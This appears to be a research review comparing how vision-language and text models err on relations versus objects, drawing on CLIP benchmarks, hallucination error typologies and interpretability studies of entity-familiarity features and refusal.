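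None of these three benchmarks includes questions about objects, so the scores show that models have improved on relations but not whether they now handle relations as well as objects. The most recent figures comparing the two are still those of Zhou and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did about 15 points worse on relations than on existence, though the questions did not match across types. In the better-matched FINER test, Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older model, had a gap of between zero and 8 points. The gap therefore seems to persist in the commercial models of late 2025, though its size is uncertain. These tests do not cover the models of late 2026, and models differ too much to assume that the same figures apply to newer ones.

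## Can image–text matching models tell who does what to whom?

An image–text matching model takes a picture and a caption and scores how well they fit, but it writes no text. The score is useful for searching picture collections or choosing the best of several captions. The best-known matching model is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. LLaVA-1.5, which does write text, uses CLIP's image encoder, so CLIP's weaknesses may also matter for models that write.

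CLIP and similar models are good at checking which objects are in a picture but poor at checking how those objects are related. They do about as badly when two attributes are swapped as when two objects are, so the problem is not limited to relations.

### How CLIP is trained

CLIP scores how well an image and a caption match. One network turns the image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and another turns the caption into a vector of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is highest when they point the same way. Everything the caption says about who does what has to fit into a single vector.

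*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million images with captions, in batches of 32,768. In each batch the model computes the score s(j,k) of every image j with every caption k. The loss for image j is

−log [ exp(s(j,j)/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(s(j,k)/τ) ]

where τ is a scaling factor that the model learns. The loss is small when the image scores much higher with its own caption than with any other caption in the batch. The same formula applies to each caption against all the images, and training lowers the average of the two. Researchers call this a contrastive loss.

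Suppose a CLIP training batch contains a photograph with the caption "the horse eats the grass". To get a low loss, CLIP has to score this caption above 32,767 others, most of them about unrelated things. A model that used only the words "horse", "grass" and "eats", and ignored their order, would nearly always succeed. It would fail if the batch also contained "the grass eats the horse", because the two captions would get the same score and the loss for that photograph could not fall below log 2 (about 0.69, compared with about 10.4 for random guessing over the whole batch). But according to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), even very large batches rarely contain two captions with the same content and a different word order or relation.

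In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how well models match images to captions without word order. They shuffled all the words in the captions of 5,000 COCO images and asked models to find the right caption for each image. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50% of the images with normal captions and 34% with shuffled ones. BLIP, another model, went from 81% to 69%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call such losses marginal. CLIP's loss is larger than that, but 34% is still far above chance with thousands of captions to choose from. Most of what a model needs for this task is in the words alone, so training it to match images and captions gives it little reason to learn word order.

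### Two pictures and one set of words

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, supplied the pairs that ordinary training lacks. Four experts put together 400 items, each with two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The model scores all four combinations of image and caption, and Thrush and colleagues derive three results from them:

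- An item passes on the text score if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption.
- It passes on the image score if each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other image.
- It passes on the group score if it passes on both.

Random guessing would score 25% on the text score and 25% on the image score, as on other paired tests. For the group score, both correct image–text pairs must score higher than both wrong ones. There are six ways to choose which two of the four pairs score highest, only one of which is correct, so chance is 1/6, or 16.7%.

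People scored 89.5% on text, 88.5% on image and 85.5% on group. CLIP scored 30.8%, 10.5% and 8.0%. The best text score of any model was 38.0%, and no model reached chance on the image or group score. A model can score below chance if it gives the same image a higher score whatever the caption. It then fails the image test every time, while random scores would pass a quarter of the time. Thrush and colleagues found signs of this in items where both images came from the same photo series, since most models had a group score of zero on them.

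Thrush and colleagues also sort the items by whether the swapped words are objects or relations, and CLIP's text score was higher for objects (35% against 23%). This difference doesn't show whether relational claims are harder than existence claims, because swapping objects such as "mug" and "grass" also changes a relation, and the "relation" swaps include adjectives. Both captions in an item always name the same things, so Winoground has no existence questions for comparison.

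Winoground also tests much more than relations. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) found 38 items where the decisive detail is small or blurred, 56 with unusual images and 50 with unusual text, such as the caption "the water rests below the sail" for a photograph of a boat. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) gives their figure for items that need complex reasoning as 19.5%. One of these requires the model to read French words for hot and cold. Some captions fit both images, and some pairs depend on an idiom, like "fishing for compliments". Only 171 of the 400 items had no such complication.

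CLIP and the two other models that Diwan and colleagues tested also did poorly on those 171, so the complications do not fully explain the failure. But general trouble with the images explains some of it. CLIP ranked the right image in its top two, out of all 800, for only 54% of captions, and a model could score 100% on this measure without telling the two images of an item apart.

### Relations, attributes and word order compared

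With 171 clean items it is hard to say much about particular relations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a far larger benchmark, ARO, from Visual Genome and two collections of captioned photographs. In the relation test, a model chooses between a caption such as "the horse is eating the grass" and the same caption with the nouns swapped. In the attribute test it chooses between, for example, "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". In the order tests it has to pick a real caption over four scrambled versions. These are the results in per cent, with the relation scores averaged over the types of relation:

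| | Relations | Attributes | Order (COCO) | Order (Flickr30k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| CLIP | 59 | 62 | 46 | 59 |
| BLIP | 59 | 88 | 32 | 37 |
| X-VLM | 73 | 87 | 36 | 47 |
| FLAVA | 24 | 73 | 4 | 13 |
| CLIP, further training on COCO | 63 | 65 | 36 | 50 |
| NegCLIP | 81 | 71 | 86 | 91 |

CLIP is nearly as weak on attributes as on relations. BLIP, X-VLM and FLAVA do much better on attributes, so relations are harder for them, even though both tests rearrange the words of a caption. FLAVA scores 24% on relations, while a model that ignored word order would score 50%. FLAVA's scores therefore do depend on word order, but it usually scores the wrong order higher.

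Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose a remedy called NegCLIP. They trained CLIP further on COCO and added hard negatives, or near misses, to each batch. These were a false version of each caption, made by swapping nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases, and photographs that closely resembled those already in the batch. The relation score rose from 59% to 81% and the COCO order score from 46% to 86%, while the score on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, fell by three points. Further training on COCO without the hard negatives hardly helped with relations and made the order scores worse.

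### Choosing the caption without looking at the picture

Nie and colleagues tried to avoid absurd captions such as "the grass is eating the horse" in MMRel. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how much such captions matter by giving the captions from ARO and two similar benchmarks to two models that cannot process images. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks, a text-only model did better than the best of 17 CLIP models.

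This undermines the reported improvements more than the reported failures. CLIP did badly on ARO even though the captions alone were enough to identify the right answer, so it would be unlikely to do better on a harder test. But a model trained on swapped captions can learn to give low scores to odd sentences, and its ARO results will then rise whether or not it has learned anything about pictures.

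NegCLIP's results on single relations fit this suspicion. On "wearing" it went from 47% to 99% and on "riding" from 71% to 98%. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", which make up about two thirds of the relation questions, it stayed at 50%. A shirt cannot wear a man, but a cup can be on either side of a plate, so plausibility is no help with left and right. (These questions do not dominate the average score because each type of relation counts equally.)

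Hsieh and colleagues then built SugarCrepe, in which the text alone reveals much less about which caption is true. ChatGPT wrote fluent and sensible false captions for COCO images, and people removed any that were true of the picture. For each remaining pair, Hsieh and colleagues measured the gap between the scores that Vera and the grammar checker gave the true and false captions. They then discarded pairs until every gap favoring the true caption had a matching gap favoring the false one. On the 7,512 pairs left, both text-only models score about 50%.

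NegCLIP lost most of its advantage on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, where it scored 75% and a CLIP model given the same further training without hard negatives scored 71%. On captions with words swapped by the older method, the scores were 94% and 69%.

### Replacing, swapping and adding

SugarCrepe comes closer than the other tests to comparing existence claims with relational ones. Its false captions replace an object, an attribute or a relation, swap two objects or two attributes, or add an object or an attribute. The pictures, the format and the filtering are the same throughout. Four of the CLIP models scored as follows, in per cent:

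| | Replace object | Replace attribute | Replace relation | Swap objects | Swap attributes | Add object | Add attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B-32 | 90.9 | 80.1 | 69.2 | 61.4 | 64.0 | 77.2 | 68.8 |
| OpenAI RN50x64 | 94.5 | 83.5 | 70.6 | 61.8 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| DataComp ViT-L-14 | 95.5 | 84.5 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 66.8 | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| LAION ViT-bigG-14 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 74.8 | 62.2 | 74.9 | 92.2 | 84.5 |
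| People | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

When one word in a caption changes, all four models do best on objects, worse on attributes and worst on relations. Corrected for guessing, the LAION model scores about 0.93 on replaced objects, 0.76 on attributes and 0.50 on relations. Word order does not explain these errors, because a model that ignored order could still detect that "standing" does not fit a picture of someone sitting. CLIP models therefore seem to handle relation words poorly, as well as word order.

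Some of this gap probably comes from how Hsieh and colleagues made the false captions. They asked ChatGPT for replacement objects that would make the scene as different as possible, so a caption about two bears fighting in the water became one about a flock of ducks. A man standing in front of a laptop is much closer to a man sitting in front of one. The gap would probably shrink if the false objects had been chosen to be plausible, as POPE's adversarial objects were.

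Swapping words within a caption is the purest test of whether a model can tell who does what. In one pair, the true caption says a man is swinging a tennis racket while a group of people watches, and the false one says the group is swinging and the man is watching. The models in the table score between 61% and 65% on such pairs. The LAION model has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest OpenAI model and was trained on five times as much data, but it scores less than a point higher. Swapped attributes are nearly as hard for most of the models. When a caption has the right words in the wrong arrangement, it seems to matter little whether nouns or adjectives are misplaced.

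### Is the information missing or lost in the comparison?

A wrong score could mean that CLIP's vectors don't record which word goes with which, or that they do but the comparison between them doesn't use that information. Only retraining the encoders would help with the first problem, but a small adjustment might be enough for the second.

Diwan and colleagues found early evidence for the second in UNITER and LXMERT, two older models that combine image and text inside one network. They paraphrased each Winoground caption and trained a simple classifier to separate the paraphrases of one caption from those of its twin. The classifier separated them perfectly in over 80% of cases, compared with less than 20% when the labels were shuffled. The models still could not match the paraphrases to the images. The classifier almost never worked for CLIP, although a more flexible one beat chance by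 about 10 points.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP on attributes, using simple scenes such as a red cube beside a blue sphere. They trained small classifiers to read the colour of a given object from CLIP's vectors. The classifiers were right 96% of the time from the image vector and 100% from the caption vector. But when CLIP itself had to choose between the true caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 58% of the time.

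Koishigarina and colleagues compare the 96% with a chance level of 12%, because there are eight colours. Their control model, trained to register colours without linking them to objects, is a fairer baseline. Probes on its vectors got 66% on images and 85% on captions. Probes on the real vectors still did better, so those vectors do contain information about which colour belongs to which object. In pictures with many objects, accuracy from image vectors fell to about 60%.

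As a repair, Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied each caption vector by a single matrix before comparing it with the image, leaving CLIP unchanged. They trained the matrix on true and swapped captions. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% in the simple scenes and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, about as high as NegCLIP's. The relation score on ARO also rose, from 63% to 82%, but the matrix could have raised it just by giving absurd captions lower scores, so the SugarCrepe result is better evidence.

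The case is weaker for relations. The probes tested for colours and similar attributes, not for who was acting on whom. The matrix improved results on a test of spatial relations only when its training included spatial examples.

### Can one vector hold a relation at all?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the problem is more fundamental and comes from representing each image and each text as a single vector and comparing them by cosine similarity. They present a proof that no embedding space of this kind can represent which objects are in a picture and also correctly represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation.

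The argument for binding starts from a picture of a car and a ball. Its vector should be close to the vectors for "car" and "ball" and far from those for everything else, and Kang and colleagues show that the best position is in the direction of the sum, car + ball. A red car should still be close to "car", so its vector is the car vector with a small shift towards "red". A picture of a red car and a black ball then has a vector in the direction of

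car + ball + p·red + q·black

where p and q are small numbers. A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum, because the order of addition makes no difference. The two pictures share one vector, and no later processing can separate them. For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues derive a similar contradiction from three pictures that share some of their positions and relations.

If this held for CLIP as it is, the matrix of Koishigarina and colleagues could not have worked, and Kang and colleagues do write that re-projecting the vectors will not help. The proof probably assumes too much. Its stated condition only requires the picture to be closer to "car" than to, for example, "boat", and many vectors near the sum satisfy that. One of them could include a small extra component that records which colour belongs to which object. The proof excludes such vectors by requiring the best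 position, and it allows for random deviations from the sum but not systematic ones. The probes suggest that real CLIP vectors do deviate systematically. The proof does explain why a space organised mainly by objects leaves so little room for anything else.

Kang and colleagues instead propose keeping a vector for every word and every image patch. A small network, trained on about 20,000 examples, then scores the whole grid of word–patch similarities. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations where chance is 25%, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 31% to 64%. On SugarCrepe's swapped objects, where the captions are longer and more varied, a version adapted to natural language raised accuracy only from 60% to 64%.

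### A different scoring rule and the latest results

Winoground's group score can also understate what a model has learned. Suppose image 1 scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.29 with the other, while image 2 scores 0.25 with its own and 0.24 with the other. The model scores the right caption higher for both images. But image 1 scores higher than image 2 with both captions, so caption 2 scores higher with image 1 (0.29) than with its own image (0.25), and the model fails the item.

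In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) propose comparing whole pairings, so that an item passes if the two correct scores add up to more than the two wrong ones. The invented item passes, by 0.55 to 0.53. On Winoground, this change raises the score of SigLIP-B16, a later model of the same kind as CLIP, from 10.3% to 67%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 69.8% to 91.4%.

Chance accuracy also rises, from 1/6 to 1/2, because there are only two possible pairings. Corrected for guessing, SigLIP-B16 goes from slightly below zero to 0.34 and GPT-4.1 from 0.64 to 0.83. These gains are real but smaller than the raw ones. In a second step, Zhu and colleagues train the model on the pairings it is most confident about, without showing it the answers, then repeat this with less certain pairings. This raises SigLIP-B16 to 72.5%.

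Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.4% as the first result above the human 85.5%. The two scores are not comparable, because the people saw one image and one caption at a time, answered yes or no, and were scored under the original rule. The new rule also gives the model the useful information that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. The new rule is a good way to test whether the scores contain any information about relations. The original rule is closer to what someone needs when checking whether a single caption is true of a single picture, because they have no second pair to compare it with.

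Under the original rule, matching models have barely improved, from a group score of 8% for CLIP in 2022 to 10% for SigLIP-B16 in 2025. Models that generate text have improved much more. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, beat the best earlier result, 58.8% from GPT-4V with elaborate prompting, by 11 points. Zhu and colleagues could not test GPT-5 because it did not output the probabilities that their method needs. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger in general and may well have closed the remaining 16-point gap to the human score.

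## Do written answers get entities or relations wrong more often?

Under the labels researchers usually apply to text, models get entities wrong far more often than relations. In the most detailed count, which covers three models from 2023, entity errors outnumber relation errors by at least nine to one. But most of these entity errors probably involve real people, places and dates that the model put in the wrong claim. If we regroup the same errors by whether the thing named exists, false links between real things outnumber invented things by roughly three to one or more. The text results therefore agree with the image results better than they first appear. There is little evidence about newer models.

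### The errors in 600 answers

The count comes from FAVABENCH, a benchmark that Mishra and colleagues built from 200 questions and instructions, 50 from each of four sources. Two sources are existing collections of chatbot prompts, with questions such as when Samsung was founded. The team wrote 50 more demanding prompts themselves and made the last 50 by filling in a template from a dataset of structured facts ("Explain A.C. Cesena, including information about ground, league"). The March 2023 version of ChatGPT and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 answered every prompt, giving 600 answers.

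Twenty students marked the exact words that were wrong and assigned each marked passage to one of six types. Two students worked on each answer. They agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3% of the time on its exact type. They found at least one error in 60% of ChatGPT's answers, 70% of the smaller Llama's and 65% of the larger one's. These are the shares of each model's errors, in per cent:

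| Type | Example | ChatGPT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Messi's birthday is 12 June (it is 24 June) | 42.7 | 48.6 | 55.7 |
| Relation | Messi acquired Paris Saint-Germain | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Whole sentence | Messi never captained Argentina | 18.9 | 15.7 | 19.9 |
| Invented | Messi's "famous airplane kick" | 14.2 | 17.4 | 9.5 |
| Subjective | Messi is the best player in the world | 9.9 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
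| Unverifiable | Messi sings to his family | 9.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

(The 18.9% and the 3.4% are what the other types leave of 100%.)

An appendix to the same paper gives a very different breakdown of the human annotations, with 28.4% entity errors, 2% relation errors, 3% invented things and 40.3% unverifiable statements. The exact shares deserve little weight, but entity errors outnumber relation errors in both breakdowns, by about 14 to one in the appendix.

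### Regrouping the errors

In the image tests, most models misstated relations more often than they invented objects. FAVABENCH seems to show the reverse, but its entity errors are what the first section called wrong-entity errors, which image researchers would count as false relations. For example, one answer named Viking Press as the publisher of a novel that Faber and Faber published. Both publishers and the novel exist, so only the relation is false.

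To make the comparison more like the one for images, we can add the entity and relation errors and compare the total with the invented things. The figures are 47.4% against 14.2% for ChatGPT, 52.0% against 17.4% for the smaller Llama, and 58.5% against 9.5% for the larger one. Some of the whole-sentence errors also belong with the false links. For example, "Messi never captained Argentina" denies a true relation between two real things.

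Unverifiable statements weaken this comparison. Mishra and colleagues label something as invented only if they can establish that it does not exist, so they may label an invented thing unverifiable if it leaves no trace on the web. If every unverifiable statement in the table were an invention, false links would still be more common than inventions for ChatGPT, at 47.4% versus 23.8%. Under the same assumption, the appendix's figures would make false links less common, at 30.4% versus 43.3%.

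The small number of relation errors may also be partly due to how people label errors. A false triple does not show which part is wrong. We can correct "Messi played for Chelsea" by replacing "Chelsea" with "Barcelona", which makes the mistake an entity error, or by replacing "for" with "against", which makes it a relation error. People probably tend to label it an entity error, because they read the sentence as a wrong answer to the question of which club Messi played for.

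A later study gives some support to this suspicion. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) had GPT-4 write answers and told it to plant errors of all six FAVABENCH types in them. Annotators for Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish then looked for the errors without knowing where they were. Of the 5,777 passages they marked, they labelled 1,287 as entity errors and only 145 as relation errors. That 2.5% is about the same share as in FAVABENCH, even though GPT-4 was told to plant relation errors. GPT-4 may have planted few of them, or the annotators may have assigned many to other types, so a small share of relation errors does not show that models rarely misstate relations.

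### What the regrouping hides

Many entity errors are wrong dates or numbers. A date of birth can equally well count as an attribute of one person, as it did in the first section. The same answer about the novel called its publisher American instead of British, and nationality is also closer to an attribute. FAVABENCH has no separate figure for such attribute errors, but with them removed, false links would still outnumber invented things unless they made up about 78% or more of ChatGPT's entity errors, 71% of the smaller Llama's or 88% of the larger one's.

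These figures are also shares of errors and not error rates, because nobody counted the true claims in the answers.

A rough argument suggests that relational claims would still have the higher error rate. Written answers mostly imply that a thing exists by linking it to something else. If every link introduces one new thing, an answer contains about as many links as implied existence claims, and the shares of errors can stand in for error rates. Any link to an invented thing is also false, so ChatGPT would have about 62 false links for every 14 false existence claims, or just over four to one. Answers do return to things they have already named, which adds links without adding things. If there were twice as many links as things, the ratio of the error rates would be only about two to one.

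### How well detectors find each type

Relation errors could also be rare in such counts because they are easy to overlook. The detectors that Mishra and colleagues tested offer a limited check on this. Their own detector, FAVA, is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that they trained on about 35,000 passages, most of them with planted errors. It receives five retrieved Wikipedia documents along with the answer, and has to mark the errors and name their types. They also gave the task to GPT-4, without any documents. These are the F1 scores for three of the types:

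| | Entity | Relation | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers: GPT-4 | 38.6 | 16.6 | 22.2 |
| ChatGPT's answers: FAVA | 54.5 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 2 70B's answers: GPT-4 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama 2 70B's answers: FAVA | 57.3 | 34.5 | 52.2 |

FAVA does worse on relation errors than on entity errors in both sets of answers, while GPT-4 does worse in one set and slightly better in the other. The relation scores rest on very few cases, so one more correct detection would change them a great deal. For example, FAVA found exactly a third of the relation errors in ChatGPT's answers, and one in five of the relation errors it flagged was real, which is what we would see if there were three errors and it flagged five, one of them correctly.

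Some of the published scores also conflict with each other. Mishra and colleagues report that FAVA has an F1 of 54.5 for entity errors in ChatGPT's answers and 52.2 for invented things in the larger Llama's, but the precision and recall they report imply about 43 and 35. With the recalculated scores, FAVA has as much trouble with inventions as with relations. Mishra and colleagues' explanation is that one document is often enough to refute a wrong date, while establishing that something does not exist requires searching through many.

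### Error rates by kind of word

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates for words rather than claims. Yeh and colleagues started with 157 ChatGPT biographies that an earlier project had split into atomic facts, the smallest statements that someone can check separately. For example, "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" contains a true fact about the date and a false one about the place. GPT-4o then identified the words that made each false fact wrong, here "Ramos Mejia", and Yeh and colleagues corrected its work by hand. The resulting dataset, HalluEntity, has 18,785 labelled units of one or more words, 15% of which are wrong.

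| Kind of word | Share of all words | Share of these that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% |
| Nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% |
| Prepositions | 15.1% | 11.7% |

A sentence usually has more names and numbers than verbs, so we might expect more errors in them even if every word were equally reliable. The rates in HalluEntity account for this difference, and names are still wrong more than twice as often as prepositions. But this comparison has the same weakness as the FAVABENCH labels. When "He was born in Ramos Mejia" is false, the rule marks the place as the error and treats "in" as neutral.

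Multiplying each error rate in HalluEntity by how common the words are gives an estimated three to four wrong words in proper nouns for every wrong number. Month names are proper nouns, so dates account for more of the errors than the figure for numbers suggests. If the errors in FAVABENCH are at all similar, dates and numbers probably make up less than the 71% to 88% that would overturn the regrouping.

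Errors also become more frequent as a sentence goes on. Yeh and colleagues found that 9% of the first six words were wrong, 25% of those in the middle and 36% of the last six. An English biographical sentence normally opens with its subject, whom the user has already named, and ends with the place, employer or work linked to that person. We would expect this pattern if models mostly make mistakes about what they link to a known person. Early mistakes leading to later ones could also explain it.

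Error rates also differ between types of entity. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used English biographies from an existing collection of model errors and new Chinese descriptions of 90 subjects, split equally between obscure, moderately known and popular ones. They broke the texts into atomic facts, used software to pick out the named entities, including dates and numbers, and calculated the share of each type that appeared in a false fact. Numbers and dates had the highest rates, but the rates for people and man-made things such as works and products were also notable.

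Qiu and colleagues' result for people seems to disagree with HalluEntity, where personal names had the lowest error rate of any entity type, at 13.4%. The two studies probably differ because they count errors differently. In "Messi was born on 12 June", HalluEntity would mark only the date, while Qiu and colleagues would count both Messi and the date, because both appear in a false fact. Their figure for people therefore partly measures how often models say false things about people, whether or not the name is wrong. Their method ignores verbs and prepositions, so it cannot show how often models get the relation wrong. Both studies find that numbers are among the least reliable parts of a text, which is a reason to keep attributes separate from relations where the data allow.

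### When the model has a source text

In summarisation the model has the facts in front of it, so an error cannot come from ignorance of the subject. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had people check 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles. Their typology, which Mishra and colleagues later drew on, separates several ways of misstating a relation. The examples come from a short text saying that the first Ebola vaccine won US approval in 2019, five years after the outbreak of 2014:

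| Type | Example of the error | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The regulator rejected the Ebola vaccine | The verb |
| Entity | The regulator approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 | A participant |
| Circumstance | The regulator approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 | The time, place or manner |
| Coreference | "They say", with nobody for "they" to refer to | A pronoun or other reference |
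| Discourse link | Scientists ran trials, then sequenced the virus's DNA | The order or connection of two statements |
| Out of article | China has already started COVID-19 trials | The article does not contain it |

(A seventh type covers sentences whose grammar is too broken to understand.)

Three people judged each of 4,942 sentences from summaries in two collections, CNN/DM and XSum. CNN/DM summaries have about three sentences, while XSum summaries have a single sentence that departs further from the article's wording. The annotators found errors in 43% of the CNN/DM summaries and 92% of the XSum ones. The two most frequent types were entity and coreference errors on CNN/DM and out-of-article and entity errors on XSum, with predicate errors outside the top two in both.

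The "entity error" category again includes many false links. Pagnoni and colleagues use it even when a summary has the right participants but swaps their roles, whereas Mishra and colleagues give such a swap, "Messi acquired Paris Saint-Germain", as their example of a relation error. A coreference error also attaches a statement to the wrong thing, or to nothing. So the two most common error types on CNN/DM mostly concern how things in the article are connected. On XSum, the most common problem was material from outside the article. Such material can be about real things and can even be true, so it is not quite the same as an invented entity.

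The annotators found it hard to classify errors by type. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.58 on whether a sentence was wrong, but only 0.39 on the type of error in sentences that all three agreed were wrong. The separate counts of predicate and entity errors are therefore less certain than the total number of errors.

The summarisers date from 2015 to 2020 and are far weaker than current models. BERTSum and BART, which had extensive general training on text, made errors in 23% and 27% of their CNN/DM summaries, compared with 74% for the weakest model. Most of this improvement was in predicates, entities and circumstances. Coreference and discourse-link errors made up a larger share of the remaining errors, so the better summarisers still had trouble connecting facts.

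Later work does not clearly confirm this. *FRSUM* (2022), which tested summaries from T5 and an improved system, merged coreference, discourse-link and grammar errors into one class because they were rare. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024) uses an automated checker to assign the FRANK error types to newer summarisers' output. Trained people agreed on these types with a kappa of only 0.39, so the checker's breakdown is not strong evidence either way.

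### Newer models

The best recent count of natural errors by type covers a single Arabic model, Fanar-1-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) asked it 4,000 questions on Islam, history, science and geography, and experts marked 2,419 errors in its answers. Of these errors, 58.9% were contradictions of known facts, 27.4% were wrong or missing support for a claim, and 11.1% were fabrications.

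Wrong facts therefore outnumbered fabrications by about five to one, which is within the range of the regrouped FAVABENCH figures. The class of contradictions includes wrong names, dates, numbers, roles, causes and definitions, so it mixes attributes with relations, and Bekhouche and colleagues do not give separate shares for each. Many errors in the second class are also false links, such as attributing a statement to a scholar who never made it. The fabrications include made-up events and explanations, so invented entities alone would make up less than 11.1%.

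The mix of error types varied widely by subject. Contradictions accounted for 92.6% of the errors in science but 59.1% in geography, where fabrications reached 28.7%. On Islamic questions, wrong or missing support was the largest class, at 60.9%. The questions may also favour contradictions over fabrications, because most of them ask for a particular fact about something real. A model that gets the 2024 Arab capital of culture wrong, for example, can easily name another real city, as Fanar did.

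Other recent datasets label entity and relation errors but can't be used to measure how common each type is. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) and *InFi-Check* (2026) both use errors that their makers edited into correct text, so the proportions reflect how many of each type they chose to add. Qiu and colleagues also planted the errors in their benchmark, because they considered natural errors infrequent, unpredictable, different for every model and expensive to label.

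No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have sorted a leading model's natural errors into wrong entities, wrong relations and inventions. The FAVABENCH ratios come from 2023 models. Current models make fewer errors, but it is unknown whether the mix of error types has changed.

### Errors in newspapers

People make a similar mix of errors when they write, apart from the inventions. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 57 were for naming the wrong entity, such as Washington State instead of Oregon, 23 were for a wrong character with the right sound, often in a person's name, and 79 were for a wrong number, date or unit. Errors about what happened were less common, and include some of the 14 cases where a word had the opposite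 of the right meaning and some of the 30 where a whole phrase was wrong.

Iwamoto and colleagues also looked at 245 false answers by language models to Japanese knowledge questions. In many, the model had replaced a name with another of the same kind, such as one former prime minister with another. The tendency to put the wrong name or number into an otherwise sound sentence is therefore not unique to language models, and may have more to do with how factual sentences work than with how models work. But Iwamoto and colleagues sorted the newspaper's errors into 11 categories, and none is for things that do not exist. Published corrections cover only the mistakes that someone noticed, but someone would probably notice an invented person or company in a newspaper.

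## Does recognising a name stop a model from inventing facts about it?

Recognising a name does not stop a model from inventing facts about it, and can make invention more likely. Language models have internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Models trained to admit ignorance are less likely to refuse when a name is familiar, even if they lack the particular fact. A model can therefore recognise both a researcher and a paper and still wrongly claim that the researcher wrote the paper.

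Whether a model invents facts also depends on the relation. Small models seem to invent answers more readily for relations with a simple pattern, such as which country a landmark is in, than for those they must learn case by case, such as who runs a company.

### A signal for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such signals in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into thousands of features, to find features that were active at the end of a name only for known entities or only for unknown ones.

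The best features worked for all four types of entity. The known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues altered them while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. The unaltered model refused some questions, and it refused almost all of them when the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but changing the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the unknown-entity feature reduced them a lot. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend mainly on a signal that the name is unfamiliar.

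These interventions added a signal about twice as large as the original activations, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models. The balance between the two directions may also vary, since *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that such steering can suppress refusals as easily as induce them.

The features also affect how a model looks up facts. In Gemma 2, some later parts of the network move information from the end of a name to where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these parts attend less to the name, even a well-known one, and strengthening the known-entity feature made them attend more. However, attending more to a name cannot retrieve a fact that the model never learned. When asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, Gemma refused to answer, but it made something up when the known-entity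 feature was strengthened.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refusal appears to be the default. Features that promote a "can't answer" response are active whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name was unfamiliar. When researchers strengthened its known-answer features, it answered with a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened the same features for a question about Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

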